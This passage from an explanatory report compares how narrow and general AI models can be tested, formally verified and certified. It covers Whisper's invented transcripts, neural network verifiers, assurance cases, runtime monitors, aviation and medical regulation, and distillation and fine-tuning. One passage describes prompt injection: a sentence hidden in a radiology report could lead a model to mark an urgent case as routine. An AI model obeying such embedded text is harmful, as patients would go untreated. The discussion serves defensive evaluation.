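In 187 segments, or 1.4%, Whisper added phrases or whole sentences that nobody spoke. The rest of the transcript was often accurate. After one speaker mentioned bread and peanut butter, Whisper added a line about softened butter in a large mixing bowl in the first run, and one about dipping sticks in egg wash in the second. Gebru's "terror knife" seems to come from this study too, although the speaker in the study was describing a boy and an umbrella, not a necklace.

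Koenecke and colleagues classed 38% of the transcripts with invented text as harmful because they contained violence, false claims about people, or false signs of authority such as a made-up web address. The true rate of invented text is probably higher than 1.4%, since the method misses any invented sentence that Whisper produced in the same words both times.

Whisper invented text in 1.7% of segments from people with aphasia and 1.2% of segments from other speakers. Pauses may explain part of this difference. On average, 41% of a recording from a speaker with aphasia contained no voice, compared with 15% for other speakers, and invented text was more likely in segments with a larger silent share. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (Zolkepli, 2026) gives a plausible reason for this. The part of Whisper that writes the transcript is a language model guided by the sound, and when the sound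 contains little or no speech, the model still writes likely text. This would explain why Whisper sometimes ends a transcript by thanking viewers for watching.

Koenecke and colleagues also ran the 187 segments through services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft, AssemblyAI and Rev AI, and found no comparable invented text in any of them. The researchers had selected these segments because Whisper failed on them, which makes the comparison less decisive. Zero failures in 187 tests is also consistent with a failure rate of up to 1.6%, which is above Whisper's own average.

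*Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies* (Mei, Choi and colleagues, 2026), a later study by some of the same researchers, makes a fairer comparison. The researchers used 6,185 segments that the six services had transcribed in October 2023. They confirmed invented text in at least 0.9% of Whisper's transcripts and found none in those from the other five services. This supports Gebru's complaint about Whisper, which probably did have a fault in 2023 that its competitors lacked.

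### What the usual score leaves out

A tester who looked only at word error rates would have missed this fault. An invented sentence of 12 words in a 600-word interview adds two percentage points to the error rate, as much as 12 trivial slips such as "a" for "the". In the comparison by Mei and colleagues, Whisper's word error rate was third best of the six for people with a mild type of aphasia. A clear task therefore doesn't guarantee that testers will measure the right thing.

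Averages also hide differences between groups of speakers. Across the six services, the average word error rate was 7% for speakers without aphasia, 13% for those with fluent aphasia and 21% for those with non-fluent aphasia, who struggle to produce words. Whisper did well on the mild type of aphasia but was the worst of the six on the most severe type.

Even the right answer is partly a matter of choice, because someone has to decide whether a transcript should include "um", half-finished words and repetitions. Mei and colleagues found that Whisper beat Amazon's service when they left most of these in, and that Amazon's beat Whisper when they removed them. All six people with aphasia who answered the researchers' question about this preferred the cleaned-up version. The right answer is less obvious than Wang and colleagues suggest, but the disagreement is over a few scoring rules, which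 a tester can write down and others can apply.

Whisper doesn't fully meet the reproducibility condition either. *Evaluating Speech-to-Text Systems with PennSound* (2025) reports that two runs with the same settings usually give slightly different transcripts and different invented text, and it attributes some of the variation between versions to this. A rate measured over thousands of segments can still be stable even if individual transcripts vary.

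Any such rate also needs a unit. If Whisper invents text in 1.4% of ten-second segments, and does so independently each time, a ten-minute conversation has a 57% chance of containing at least one invention. *Does Whisper understand Swiss German?* (2024) found invented sentences in 4 of 16 transcripts of whole conversations. A clinic that reads "about 1%" in a brochure should ask whether this means 1% of segments or 1% of appointments.

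### Do later versions still do it?

Whisper improved greatly on recordings of people speaking after OpenAI updated it in late November 2023. When Koenecke and colleagues repeated their test in December, it still invented text for 12 of the 187 segments. They also reran 250 randomly chosen segments and found new invented text in one.

Zolkepli, who works for a Malaysian company, tested three versions of Whisper on 1,810 clips in which nobody speaks. The table gives the share of clips for which each version produced text.

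| Type of clip | large-v2 | large-v3 | large-v3-turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Room noise (42 clips) | 85.7% | 61.9% | 59.5% |
| Music (600 clips) | 98.7% | 97.0% | 96.7% |
| Other sounds without voices (1,168 clips) | 98.8% | 89.9% | 80.7% |

These figures are far higher than 1.4% partly because the clips contain no speech. Zolkepli also switched off one of Whisper's safeguards, which tries again with different settings when a transcript looks wrong. He argues that companies often run Whisper on software that lacks most such safeguards, so the test may be realistic for them, but it doesn't show how OpenAI's paid service behaves.

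Other researchers get different numbers for the same fault. Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026), in *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, measured rates of 86.9% for large-v3 and 72.6% for the much smaller Whisper small on audio without speech. *AURA* (2026), which proposes a way to reduce the problem, reports 89% or 98% for large-v3 on city sounds, depending on whether the researchers standardised the text before counting. Barański and colleagues (2025), in *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*, got only 40.3%, according to *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026). The clips and counting methods differ, so none of these figures can be taken as Whisper's general failure rate, but all the studies found that large-v3 still had the fault.

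Ordinary test collections rarely reveal this failure because they consist of speech. Zolkepli searched several collections for clips on which Whisper got stuck repeating itself or wrote words where a separate program detected no voice. He found such failures in 0.01% of clips from a collection of carefully read speech and 0.41% from GigaSpeech, which contains podcasts and YouTube videos cut so that every clip has someone talking. He found them in 54.7% of clips from AudioSet, which also comes from YouTube but isn't cut this way. The first two collections lacked clips of only silence or background noise, so a developer who tested only on them would have concluded that the model hardly ever failed.

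Testing on silence is easy once someone thinks of it, because the correct transcript is empty and a computer can score the result without a human transcriber. But a model that never wrote anything would get a perfect score, so the tester must also check that the model still transcribes real speech. Zolkepli gives the example of a version of Whisper that other developers fine-tuned for Malay, partly to stop it inventing text. It wrote words for only 9.3% of the voiceless sounds in the table's last row, but it recovered just 41.1% of spoken phrases, compared with 69.8% for an original OpenAI model.

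Engineers can use both scores to look for a fix that reduces invented text without making the model miss real speech. Zolkepli fine-tuned Whisper on silence and on recordings in which a synthetic voice says the phrases Whisper tends to invent. This cut the rate of invented text on room noise from 61.9% to 2.4% and raised the recovery of real phrases to 82.7%, though the model still produced words for 47.8% of real-world recordings without voices. One of the methods that *AURA* compares reduced the rate on city sounds to about 2%, while the word error rate on clear speech rose only from 1.9% to 2.1%. These good results were possible because everyone agrees that a transcript of silence should be empty.

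Speech recognisers from other developers now have the problem that Koenecke and colleagues believed in 2024 was specific to OpenAI. In *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), three newer recognisers (Qwen3-ASR, Seed-ASR and FunASR) wrote text for 25% to 29% of files containing only noise. The researchers compiled the test set themselves and were promoting their own system, which wrote text for 4.5% of the files. Even so, the high rates for the other three systems suggest that the problem comes from a common way of building speech recognisers rather than from one company's carelessness.

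### Can a general model take the same test?

The formula for the failure rate doesn't depend on how a model works or what else it can do. If the interface only lets the hospital's fine-tuned language model sort radiology reports into urgent and routine, the hospital can test it on 2,995 reports. If it makes no mistakes, the hospital can claim the same 0.1% bound on the failure rate as the maker of a narrow model. On this view, testability depends on how a model is used, so a narrow model isn't inherently easier to test.

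This objection is largely correct. Wang and colleagues make a similar point when they recommend that regulators generally target the uses and consequences of AI systems instead of technical features of the models. They also argue that some harms become visible only when a model is considered together with its application. The three million tests are a problem for a developer who wants to vouch for every use of a general model, which the hospital doesn't need to do.

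The developer of a narrow model knows what customers will use it for and can test it for that use before selling it, often with a customer's help. The developer of a general model can't foresee most of its uses, so each hospital that adopts it has to design and pay for its own test. A large teaching hospital can probably do this, but a village clinic may have to trust someone else's results.

It is also harder to be sure that a general-purpose model's test set was kept out of its training data. A developer who trained a narrow model on 50,000 reports knows which reports they were. A hospital that rents a language model trained on trillions of words usually has no way to check whether the test questions were among them, so a good score could reflect memorization. This is mainly a problem with published test sets, since private patient records are unlikely to have been in the training data.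 Koenecke and colleagues dealt with it by testing Whisper on an archive licensed only for research, which OpenAI was unlikely to have used for training.

Open-ended inputs also make testing harder. A tumour detector receives a grid of pixels from a scanner, whereas a text box can receive a report in Portuguese, two patients' reports pasted together, or text that isn't a report at all. But a narrow model trained from scratch to sort reports would also have to process text, and it might handle Portuguese worse than a general-purpose model. The difficulty therefore comes more from free text than from general-purpose models, and the hospital can reduce it by checking each report's format before passing it to the model.

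Instructions hidden in the input are a more serious problem for the general model. A language model receives the hospital's instructions and the patient's report as one stream of text, so it may treat part of the report as an instruction. For example, it might follow a sentence that someone added to the report to have the case marked as routine. A model trained only to match reports with labels has not learned to follow instructions, although an attacker may still find words that make it choose the wrong label.

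Random tests are weak evidence of resistance to either kind of attack, because the 0.1% bound applies to randomly drawn reports and an attacker chooses what to write. A system could pass all 2,995 tests and still obey a particular hidden sentence every time. Restricting the output to two labels limits the damage to a wrong label, but a wrong label on an urgent scan can seriously harm the patient.

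Finally, a test result applies only to the version tested. Between the spring and December of 2023, the invented text disappeared from 175 of the 187 segments, and Koenecke and colleagues could only say that OpenAI's November update was the likely reason. The change would have benefited patients, but a hospital that had carefully tested the earlier service would then have been using one it had never tested, and the next update could make things worse. If the provider changed the model every month and the hospital wanted a new test set each time, the hospital would need almost 36,000 labelled reports a year.

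This problem comes from renting a model, so a rented narrow model has it too. Google, for example, has released two newer versions of the speech model that Mei and colleagues tested. Anyone can download Whisper, or many small general-purpose language models, and keep a copy that never changes. A hospital that keeps its own copy of a small general-purpose language model, fixes the wording of the prompt and allows only two outputs can test it on ordinary reports almost as well as it could test a narrow model. The hospital would still need separate protection against people who put instructions in the reports.

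## What can be proved or certified about a narrow model?

Random tests reveal little about inputs that an attacker chooses, or about failures too rare to turn up in a few thousand trials. Formal verification can cover both by proving mathematically that a model's output stays within set limits for every input in a stated region.

An engineer starts by writing down a region X of inputs and a set Y of acceptable outputs. If f is the function that the model computes, the claim to prove is:

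for every x in X, f(x) is in Y

For a network that tells a drone how to avoid other aircraft, X might contain every situation in which another aircraft is close and straight ahead, and Y every output except "no conflict". A program called a verifier then proves the claim, finds a counterexample (an input in X whose output is outside Y), or runs out of time.

Narrowness makes a model easier to prove things about or certify, because developers can sometimes describe the inputs and acceptable outputs of a single task in numbers, which nobody knows how to do for "a helpful answer to any question".

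### A proof for a tiny network

Many neural networks are built from units that apply the function ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. This network has one input and two such units:

y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1)

Suppose an engineer wants to prove that y never exceeds 0.6 when x is between 0 and 1. Testing many values of x would find no y above 0.5, but it would not check the values of x in between.

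The quickest method is to work out the range of each unit separately. ReLU(x) lies between 0 and 1. Since 2x − 1 runs from −1 to 1, ReLU(2x − 1) also lies between 0 and 1. Their difference, y, must therefore lie between 0 − 1 = −1 and 1 − 0 = 1. These bounds are correct but too loose to prove the claim, because they pair the highest value of one unit with the lowest value of the other. ReLU(x) reaches 1 only at x = 1, where the other unit is also 1 and y is 0.

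Splitting the problem at x = 0.5 gives the exact answer. Below 0.5, 2x − 1 is negative, so the second unit outputs zero and y = x. Above 0.5, both units pass on their inputs, so y = x − (2x − 1) = 1 − x. Each half is a straight line, so its extremes are at the ends. On both halves y runs between 0 and 0.5, which proves the claim. With a limit of 0.4, the same calculation would have produced a counterexample at x = 0.5.

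This network needed only two cases because x is never negative, which leaves one undecided unit. Each undecided unit can be on or off, so n of them can have up to 2ⁿ combinations. Twenty units give about a million cases, and 300 give about 2 × 10⁹⁰. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) showed that the problem is NP-complete, which means no known method avoids this kind of growth in the worst case.

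Verifiers can often avoid splitting by finding tighter bounds. ReLU(z) is never less than αz for any α from 0 to 1, so in the example, y is at most x − α(2x − 1). With α = 0, the bound is x, which can be as high as 1. With α = 0.5, the x cancels and the bound is 0.5 everywhere, so the claim follows without a split. The verifier α,β-CROWN searches for good values of α and splits units when the bounds are still too loose.

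### From aircraft to image classifiers

Katz and colleagues built Reluplex, a neural network verifier, when other purpose-built tools could handle only 10 or 20 units in a single layer. They tried it on an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that gives unmanned aircraft turning instructions to avoid collisions. The original design looked up each manoeuvre in a table of more than two gigabytes, which was a lot for the onboard computers. Engineers had replaced the table with 45 networks totalling less than three megabytes.

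Each network has 300 ReLU units and receives five numbers: the distance to the other aircraft, its direction, its heading and the speeds of both aircraft. It scores five pieces of advice: "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn left or right. Earlier certification work had included 1.5 million simulated encounters, but no number of simulations can rule out a bad answer for an input that wasn't simulated.

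Reluplex lets units break the ReLU rule temporarily while it searches for a counterexample. It repairs them one by one, and splits a unit into its two cases only when repeated repairs have failed. After it split about 10% of the units, the bounds often determined which case applied to each of the others.

Katz and colleagues proved that 42 of the networks never output the advisory "clear of conflict" in certain situations where the other aircraft is directly ahead. For another property, Reluplex found an input for which a network's output differed from the original table, and the researchers planned to retrain that network. Proving one property for 41 networks took more than four and a half days of computing, and Reluplex ran out of time on the remaining four.

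Verifiers have improved greatly since then. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three programs settled all 186 questions about the ACAS Xu networks, with a limit of about two minutes per question. A question counts as settled if the program found either a proof or a counterexample. The table shows how the overall winner, α,β-CROWN, did on several kinds of network.

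| Network's task | Parameters | Questions | Settled by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 186 | 100% |
| Predicting the remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000 to 262,000 | 62 | 100% |
| Classifying images with a transformer | 68,000 to 76,000 | 200 | 61.5% |
| Recognising traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 45 | 80% |
| Classifying images into 100 categories | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 200 | 80% |
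| Classifying photographs (VGG-16) | 138 million | 18 | 100% |

A network's parameter count is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. VGG-16 is by far the largest network in the table, but each question about it concerned small changes to one photograph, in some cases to a single pixel. α,β-CROWN performed worst on the two transformers, even though both are tiny. Most language models are also transformers. The two in the test had already been cut down to two or three layers to make them easier to verify, and they classify only about 60% of ordinary images correctly. "Model A", the 3.8-billion-parameter language model that fits on a laptop, has 50,000 times as many parameters as the larger one.

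Another program, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer questions, but a mistaken proof would probably have gone unnoticed because the designers had removed the images for which they could find counterexamples. The organisers penalised ten of ACT's answers about other networks.

Verification can also be useful when no proof exists, because it can reveal a network's errors before the network is deployed. For all 36 of the traffic-sign questions that α,β-CROWN settled, it found a counterexample, a small change to the image that made the network misread the sign.

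### What a proof leaves out

Most importantly, a proof does not show that X and Y are the right sets. One of the ACAS Xu properties was that "clear of conflict" should never be the worst-scoring advice when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. Reluplex found counterexamples in 35 networks. The researchers then decided that this behaviour was acceptable, because the networks are designed to favour their previous advice, which may have been to turn, so the specification was wrong. It is more dangerous when a network satisfies a badly chosen property, because nobody will have a reason to look again.

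For many narrow models, nobody can state the most important property mathematically. An engineer can describe "another aircraft straight ahead" with a few inequalities, but there is no formula for "this scan contains a tumour". Verifiers of image models therefore usually prove a weaker property, that the model's answer stays the same when every pixel of a particular image changes by a small amount. If that answer matches a radiologist's correct label, the proof shows that the model is also right about nearly identical images, but the next patient's scan will almost certainly not be one of them.

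These neighbourhoods can be very small. One set of questions in the competition tested whether an indoor robot would still recognise an object after its camera moved by amounts such as a hundredth of a millimetre. α,β-CROWN proved 93 of the 100 properties, which is a good result for the verifier but little evidence of how well a robot would recognise objects while driving around a room.

Another benchmark tested small text classifiers, such as ones intended to notice when someone asks a chatbot whether it is human. It converted each sentence and several paraphrases into lists of 30 numbers and used the smallest box that contained them all. The classifier had to give the right answer everywhere in the box. It failed in 662 of 1,080 boxes, but a counterexample is a point in the box that may not correspond to any sentence. A new paraphrase could also fall outside the box, where the proof doesn't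 apply.

Developers can make networks easier to verify by training them for it, but this lowers their accuracy. Ladner and colleagues describe a classifier for small photographs of ten kinds of object, trained to resist changes of up to 2 brightness levels out of 255. It labelled 83.5% of test photographs correctly, and a verifier could prove that the correct label was stable for 66.0% of all test photographs. For a similar classifier trained to resist changes of up to 8 levels, the figures were 57.2% and 35.5%.

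The proof also depends on the verifier and the hardware. Most verifiers treat numbers as exact, but computers round them, so an output very close to a limit may cross it in practice. Verifiers have bugs too. The organisers penalised 8 of the 13 programs, including the winner, for at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. They would eventually like every program to output a proof that a separate, simpler program can check.

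Finally, a network is only part of a system. Katz and colleagues proved facts about the advice that the ACAS Xu networks give, but not that an aircraft following the advice will avoid a collision. That also depends on the sensors, how quickly the aircraft turns and what the other pilot does.

### Assurance cases

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It breaks this main claim into smaller ones until each is specific enough for a test, a proof or a document to support it.

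Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues at the University of York published a method for doing this with machine learning in 2021, called AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems). It has six stages:

1. The developers describe the system and its operating domain, and identify the safety requirements that the model must help to meet.
2. They turn these into requirements for the model itself.
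3. They show that the data for training and testing suit those requirements.
4. They justify how they designed and trained the model.
5. They verify the finished model against the requirements, by testing, proof or both.
6. They show that it still meets them when it is installed in the system.

For a tumour detector, the second stage might turn "the hospital should not miss more tumours than before" into "find at least 95% of tumours wider than six millimetres in adults, on four listed makes of scanner". The developers would then need images from all four makes at the third stage and separate results for each make at the fifth. At the sixth stage, they might discover that the hospital's network compresses images before the detector receives them.

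As with testing, a hospital could apply the method to a general-purpose chatbot only after restricting the chatbot to a few stated uses. Even for a narrow model, an assurance case is an argument, often written by people who want the model approved. Its structure makes missing evidence easier to see, but a reviewer who doesn't know that a fifth make of scanner exists won't notice that evidence about it is missing.

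Assurance cases also go out of date. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) want developers to keep updating these cases while the system is in use. Each claim would be linked to its evidence and assumptions, so that engineers could see which claims a change affects. If a new version of a component still meets its agreed requirements, they might need to recheck only that component. If the inputs have drifted, a threshold chosen from old test data may no longer be valid, even if nothing has gone wrong yet.

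### Runtime monitors

A runtime monitor is a program that watches a system in use and intervenes when a safety condition no longer holds. Zheng and colleagues recommend an established design called Simplex, which has two controllers. One is capable but too complicated to verify, and the other is simple, cautious and verified. The monitor lets the capable controller act while conditions are safe, and otherwise blocks the action or hands over to the cautious one.

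An engineer can verify a braking rule for a delivery robot without knowing anything about the robot's navigation model. Suppose the robot travels at 2 metres per second, can slow down by 2 metres per second every second, and has a monitor that checks for obstacles ten times a second. It may travel 0.2 metres before the next check, and braking takes another 2² / (2 × 2) = 1 metre. If the nearest obstacle is within 1.2 metres, the monitor must start braking, whatever the navigation model outputs.

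The robot's monitor still depends on a sensor to locate the obstacle. If the sensor misses a glass door, the robot will hit it even though the monitor's calculation is correct. Zheng and colleagues point out that some properties can't be monitored at all because they depend on future events or on facts that no sensor measures. A tumour detector has this problem, since a monitor could catch the tumours it missed only by being a better tumour detector. The monitor can reject scans from an unfamiliar machine or at the wrong resolution and send them to a radiologist, but it can't check the diagnosis.

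A monitor also needs something safe to fall back on. Stopping is usually safe for a delivery robot, but an aircraft can't stop in mid-air, so its cautious controller has to be able to keep it flying.

### What regulators accept

Aviation regulators demand the most evidence, and their methods suit machine learning poorly. *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation*, from Military & Aerospace Electronics, explains that engineers must connect the behaviour of aircraft software to written requirements and show by testing that it meets each one. They can point to the lines of code responsible for a behaviour in ordinary software, but in a neural network the behaviour is spread over thousands of weights.

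SAE International in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe, which write technical standards for the industry, formed a joint committee on this problem in 2019. Its first publication, SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*, examined why existing standards can't be reliably used for AI. The committee then drafted a standard for developing and approving aeronautical products that use machine learning, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on the draft in August 2025. Slides from the same month, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), gave June 2026 as the target for publication. EUROCAE also plans a separate analysis, targeted for June 2027, of what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning.

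The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is writing binding rules but had not adopted them by September 2026. According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, the agency published its first proposal in November 2025 and took comments until March 2026. The proposal covers AI that assists people or works cooperatively with them, and a second proposal will adapt the rules to particular areas of aviation.

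Until then, developers have EASA's guidance, which divides AI systems into levels, from those that enhance human abilities (Level 1) to advanced automation (Level 3, added in June 2026). The levels depend on how much the person still does rather than on how many tasks the AI can perform. EASA's *Artificial Intelligence* announcement describes a two-year project on practical ways to demonstrate "learning assurance", the agency's term for evidence that developers have trained a model soundly.

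The US Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 roadmap for AI safety distinguishes models that stay fixed in service from models that keep learning. Like EASA, the agency is still working out detailed guidance, so a developer can have mathematical proofs about a collision-avoidance network and still lack a settled way to get it approved.

Medical regulators have approved far more AI. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) assesses a device for a stated intended use, which suits narrow models. By mid-2025, its public list of AI-enabled devices had more than 1,200 entries, most of them for radiology. In October 2023, the agency stated that none of the devices it had authorised used generative AI or a large language model. That statement may be out of date, and the list did not mark such devices separately. In 2025, the FDA said it would look for a way to tag devices that contain foundation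 models, which are general-purpose models that developers use to build other products.

The FDA also partly addresses the problem of updates by letting a manufacturer submit a plan that describes the changes it intends to make to a model and how it will test them. If the agency approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application each time. Such a plan is easier to write for a model with one task, because the manufacturer can say in advance which results must not get worse.

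The EU AI Act regulates systems mainly according to their use. AI that helps decide who gets a job or a public benefit, for example, generally counts as high-risk, and its provider must manage risks, keep records and allow for human oversight. Article 6 exempts a system in one of these areas if it performs only "a narrow procedural task" and poses no significant risk. The Act's introductory text gives examples of such tasks, including sorting incoming documents into categories and spotting duplicate applications. The exemption never applies to a system that profiles individuals.

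The Act uses "narrow" in a special sense. A model that only ranks job applicants would be narrow by most definitions, but it remains high-risk because it influences a decision about people. A general-purpose language model used only to sort incoming post could qualify for the exemption. The Act therefore gives narrow models no general advantage.

Most of the duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amending law postponed them. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law.

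Separate duties have applied to providers of new general-purpose models since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Providers must document the model, give information to companies that build on it, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce systemic risks, including by trying to make the model misbehave, and report serious incidents. None of these duties requires a provider to prove that the model is safe for every use.

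### Could a general model be used if something else checks it?

Zheng and colleagues propose certifying AI in stages, based on how easy each component is to check. They think engineers should try to expand the part of a system in which they can specify correct behavior, check it independently and enforce it during use, rather than ask how large a model they can verify. A general-purpose model could then contribute to a safety-critical system without proof that the model itself is safe.

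Suppose an engineer asks a general-purpose model to translate an old flight-control program into a modern programming language. A separate program then tries to prove that the two versions always give the same output. If it finds an input on which they differ, the model gets that input and tries again. If the proof succeeds, the engineer can accept the translation without trusting the model, but still has to trust the checking program and the definition of "same output".

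Work of this kind, where a clear test of correctness already exists, would come first. Engineers would next learn to combine evidence about separate components into a claim about a whole system. The third step would be to certify autonomous systems as a whole, including their monitors and verified fallback controllers. Researchers would then try to verify general-purpose models directly, beginning with small ones that do a limited job such as filtering unsafe requests. Zheng and colleagues regard verification of an unrestricted general-purpose model as a distant goal and don't think safe deployment should have to wait for it.

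The verification competition shows that this approach is promising but that its results can be hard to check. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak used Claude Code, a general-purpose programming agent, to create Vibecheck in two months, and it came second. When Vibecheck reports that a network violates a property, it has to supply an input that shows the violation, and the organisers can check this by running the network on that input. But 1,947 of its 3,108 answers in the main part of the competition were claims that a property holds. The organisers could catch a mistake in these only if they already knew the answer or another program found a counterexample. They found no mistakes, which is encouraging but doesn't prove that all the claims were correct.

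The proposal also does little for tasks whose results are hard to check. A doctor who wants to know whether a general model has summarised a patient's history correctly may have to read the whole history, which removes most of the benefit. Zheng and colleagues hope that general models can help write the missing specifications, but warn that these may be consistent yet misstate what people wanted. Even a completely reliable checker would then approve wrong results, so people who understand the task would still have to review the specification.

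Their plan is a research agenda, and they say that the problem of combining evidence from separate components into a guarantee for a whole system is still unsolved. If the plan worked, it would weaken the argument that the model doing the main job must be narrow. Narrow and small programs would still have a role, because the checker, the monitor and the fallback controller have to be simple enough for engineers to verify.

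## How are narrow and small models made?

Developers can train a new model on a single task, or they can start with a general-purpose model and narrow it. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark point out in *On the creation of narrow AI* (2025) that most specialised models now come from general ones, which is convenient because the expensive part of the training is already done. But many ways of narrowing a model only make it smaller or change its answers, and leave most of its knowledge in place.

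| Method | Narrows what the model knows? | Limits what it can output? | Makes it smaller? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training from scratch on one task | Yes | Yes, if it has a fixed set of labels | Usually |
| Fine-tuning a general model | Very little | Only if the developer also replaces the output layer | No |
| Distillation (training a new model to imitate an existing one) | Depends on the examples | Not by itself | Yes, if the new model is smaller |
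| Pruning (removing parts of a network) | Not reliably | No | Yes |
| Lower-precision weights | No | No | Yes, in memory |
| Filtering the training data | Yes, on the filtered subject | No | No |

### Training from scratch

Instead of fine-tuning a language model to sort its radiology reports, the hospital could train a network from scratch. The network's last layer has one unit for each label, "urgent" and "routine". Each unit produces a score z, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

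pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The network can only output two probabilities that add up to one, whatever text it receives. Its knowledge is also limited because it learns only from the reports and their labels, though it may learn things the task doesn't require, such as which doctor writes the longest reports.

The hospital could limit the output of a general-purpose language model just as well by replacing the layer that scores possible next words with one that scores only two labels. But the model's other knowledge would stay in the layers underneath, and anyone with a copy of the model could fit a new output layer to them. The labels therefore protect against people who can only use the hospital's interface, but do little against someone who has the weights.

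Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, needed a program to mark the medical words in web pages. They compared ModernBERT-large, a ready-made general model with 395 million parameters, with a 65-million-parameter model that they trained on educational web pages. In both cases they kept the text model fixed and trained only a simple classifier on its internal representations. The small model scored 0.834 and the large one 0.812 on a measure that combines the share of medical words a program finds with the share of its marked words that are actually medical (1 is perfect). A pair of 61-million-parameter models that predicted text in opposite directions scored 0.880.

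Even these small models weren't strictly narrow. Rathi and Radford built them for one job, but the models first learned to predict text on many subjects and needed that fairly broad training to do the job well.

### When a task has parts

Michaud and colleagues suspected that some narrow skills are very hard to learn from examples of that skill alone. They tested this with an artificial task. Each input contains 64 bits (zeros and ones) and four switches. Each switch is linked to four of the 64 positions, and the network has to discover which four. If only one switch is on, the correct answer is whether the number of ones in its four positions is odd or even. The composite skill is answering correctly when all four switches are on, which depends on all 16 positions together.

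Michaud and colleagues trained 40 networks on equal numbers of examples of a composite skill and each of its four parts, so only a fifth of the examples showed the composite skill. Of these networks, 27 learned the composite skill within two billion examples, most of them within about 200 million. When they trained 40 networks on the composite skill alone, none learned it within two billion examples.

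The task is hard because even a network that has found 15 of the 16 positions does no better than a coin toss. There are about 490 trillion ways to choose 16 positions out of 64, but only 635,376 ways to choose four. After learning the four small groups, a network only has to combine four results.

If this explanation is right, extra layers should help, because an early layer could handle the small groups and a later one could combine them. Networks with two hidden layers (layers between input and output) did learn much faster than networks with one, and 27 of them succeeded, compared with 19. But networks with one hidden layer also learned the composite skill faster from the mixture than from composite examples alone, so the explanation is incomplete.

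Michaud and colleagues think this effect may partly explain why large general models do so well at specialised work. They caution that their task is "fairly contrived" and that they don't know how strong the effect is in real tasks. In many fields, developers already train good narrow models on narrow data. For example, a model that drives a car doesn't need to be trained on large amounts of text.

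The broad training in this experiment was also fairly narrow, because it consisted of four parts of the skill the researchers wanted. A developer with the same problem could add exercises on parts of the job, such as finding the ribs in a chest X-ray, and still end up with a model that only reads chest X-rays.

### Fine-tuning and adapters

Full fine-tuning lets every parameter of a general model change as it trains on examples of one task. A cheaper version, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), freezes the original parameters and trains small additions called adapters. If W is one of the model's tables of weights, the adapted model uses

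W′ = W + BA

where B has only r columns and A only r rows. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. With r = 8, A and B contain 65,536 between them, or 0.4% as many. The price is that BA can change W in only eight independent directions, which is often enough for one task.

An adapter removes no knowledge, because deleting it restores the original model exactly. Full fine-tuning is harder to undo, but it usually removes little knowledge too. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes a 2023 finding by Jain and colleagues that fine-tuning typically leaves a model's earlier abilities in place under a minimal "wrapper", and that a little more fine-tuning can revive them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally, reports the same view of fine-tuning for safety. A language model fine-tuned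 on contracts may therefore answer every question in legal language and still retain most of the chemistry it learned earlier.

### Distillation

In distillation, a student model learns to imitate the outputs of a teacher model. The teacher's probabilities contain more information than a plain label. For a badly handwritten 4, they might show that 9 is a plausible alternative and 7 a less plausible one.

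A confident teacher gives these alternatives tiny probabilities, so developers first even them out by dividing the scores by a number T, called the temperature:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

The student's probabilities q come from its own scores in the same way. Training then adjusts the student to reduce the loss, a number that measures how far it is from the teacher:

loss = T² × Σᵢ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ)

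The sum is called the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, and it is zero only when the two sets of probabilities are identical. Suppose that at T = 2 the teacher assigns probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 to 4, 9 and 7, while the student assigns 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The divergence is about 0.085, and multiplying it by T² = 4 gives a loss of 0.34. The loss includes T² because a higher temperature would otherwise weaken the training signal. *Divergence Decoding* (2026) includes the same factor but swaps the teacher and the student in the sum, which gives a different loss because the divergence isn't symmetric.

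The developer chooses the student's size, so distillation is a direct way to make a small model. The inputs determine whether the student is also narrow. A student trained on web pages about every subject becomes a small general-purpose model, while one trained only on Python programs learns what the teacher predicts about Python and not much else.

### Pruning and rounding

Pruning removes parts of a trained network, such as single units. To decide which ones to remove, Michaud and colleagues switch a unit off and measure how much the average loss L on the wanted task changes:

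score = |L with the unit − L without it|

They remove the lowest-scoring units and then retrain the network to recover lost performance. Switching off every unit in turn takes too long in large networks, so they estimate the scores from the gradient (the direction and size of the change that training would make to each parameter).

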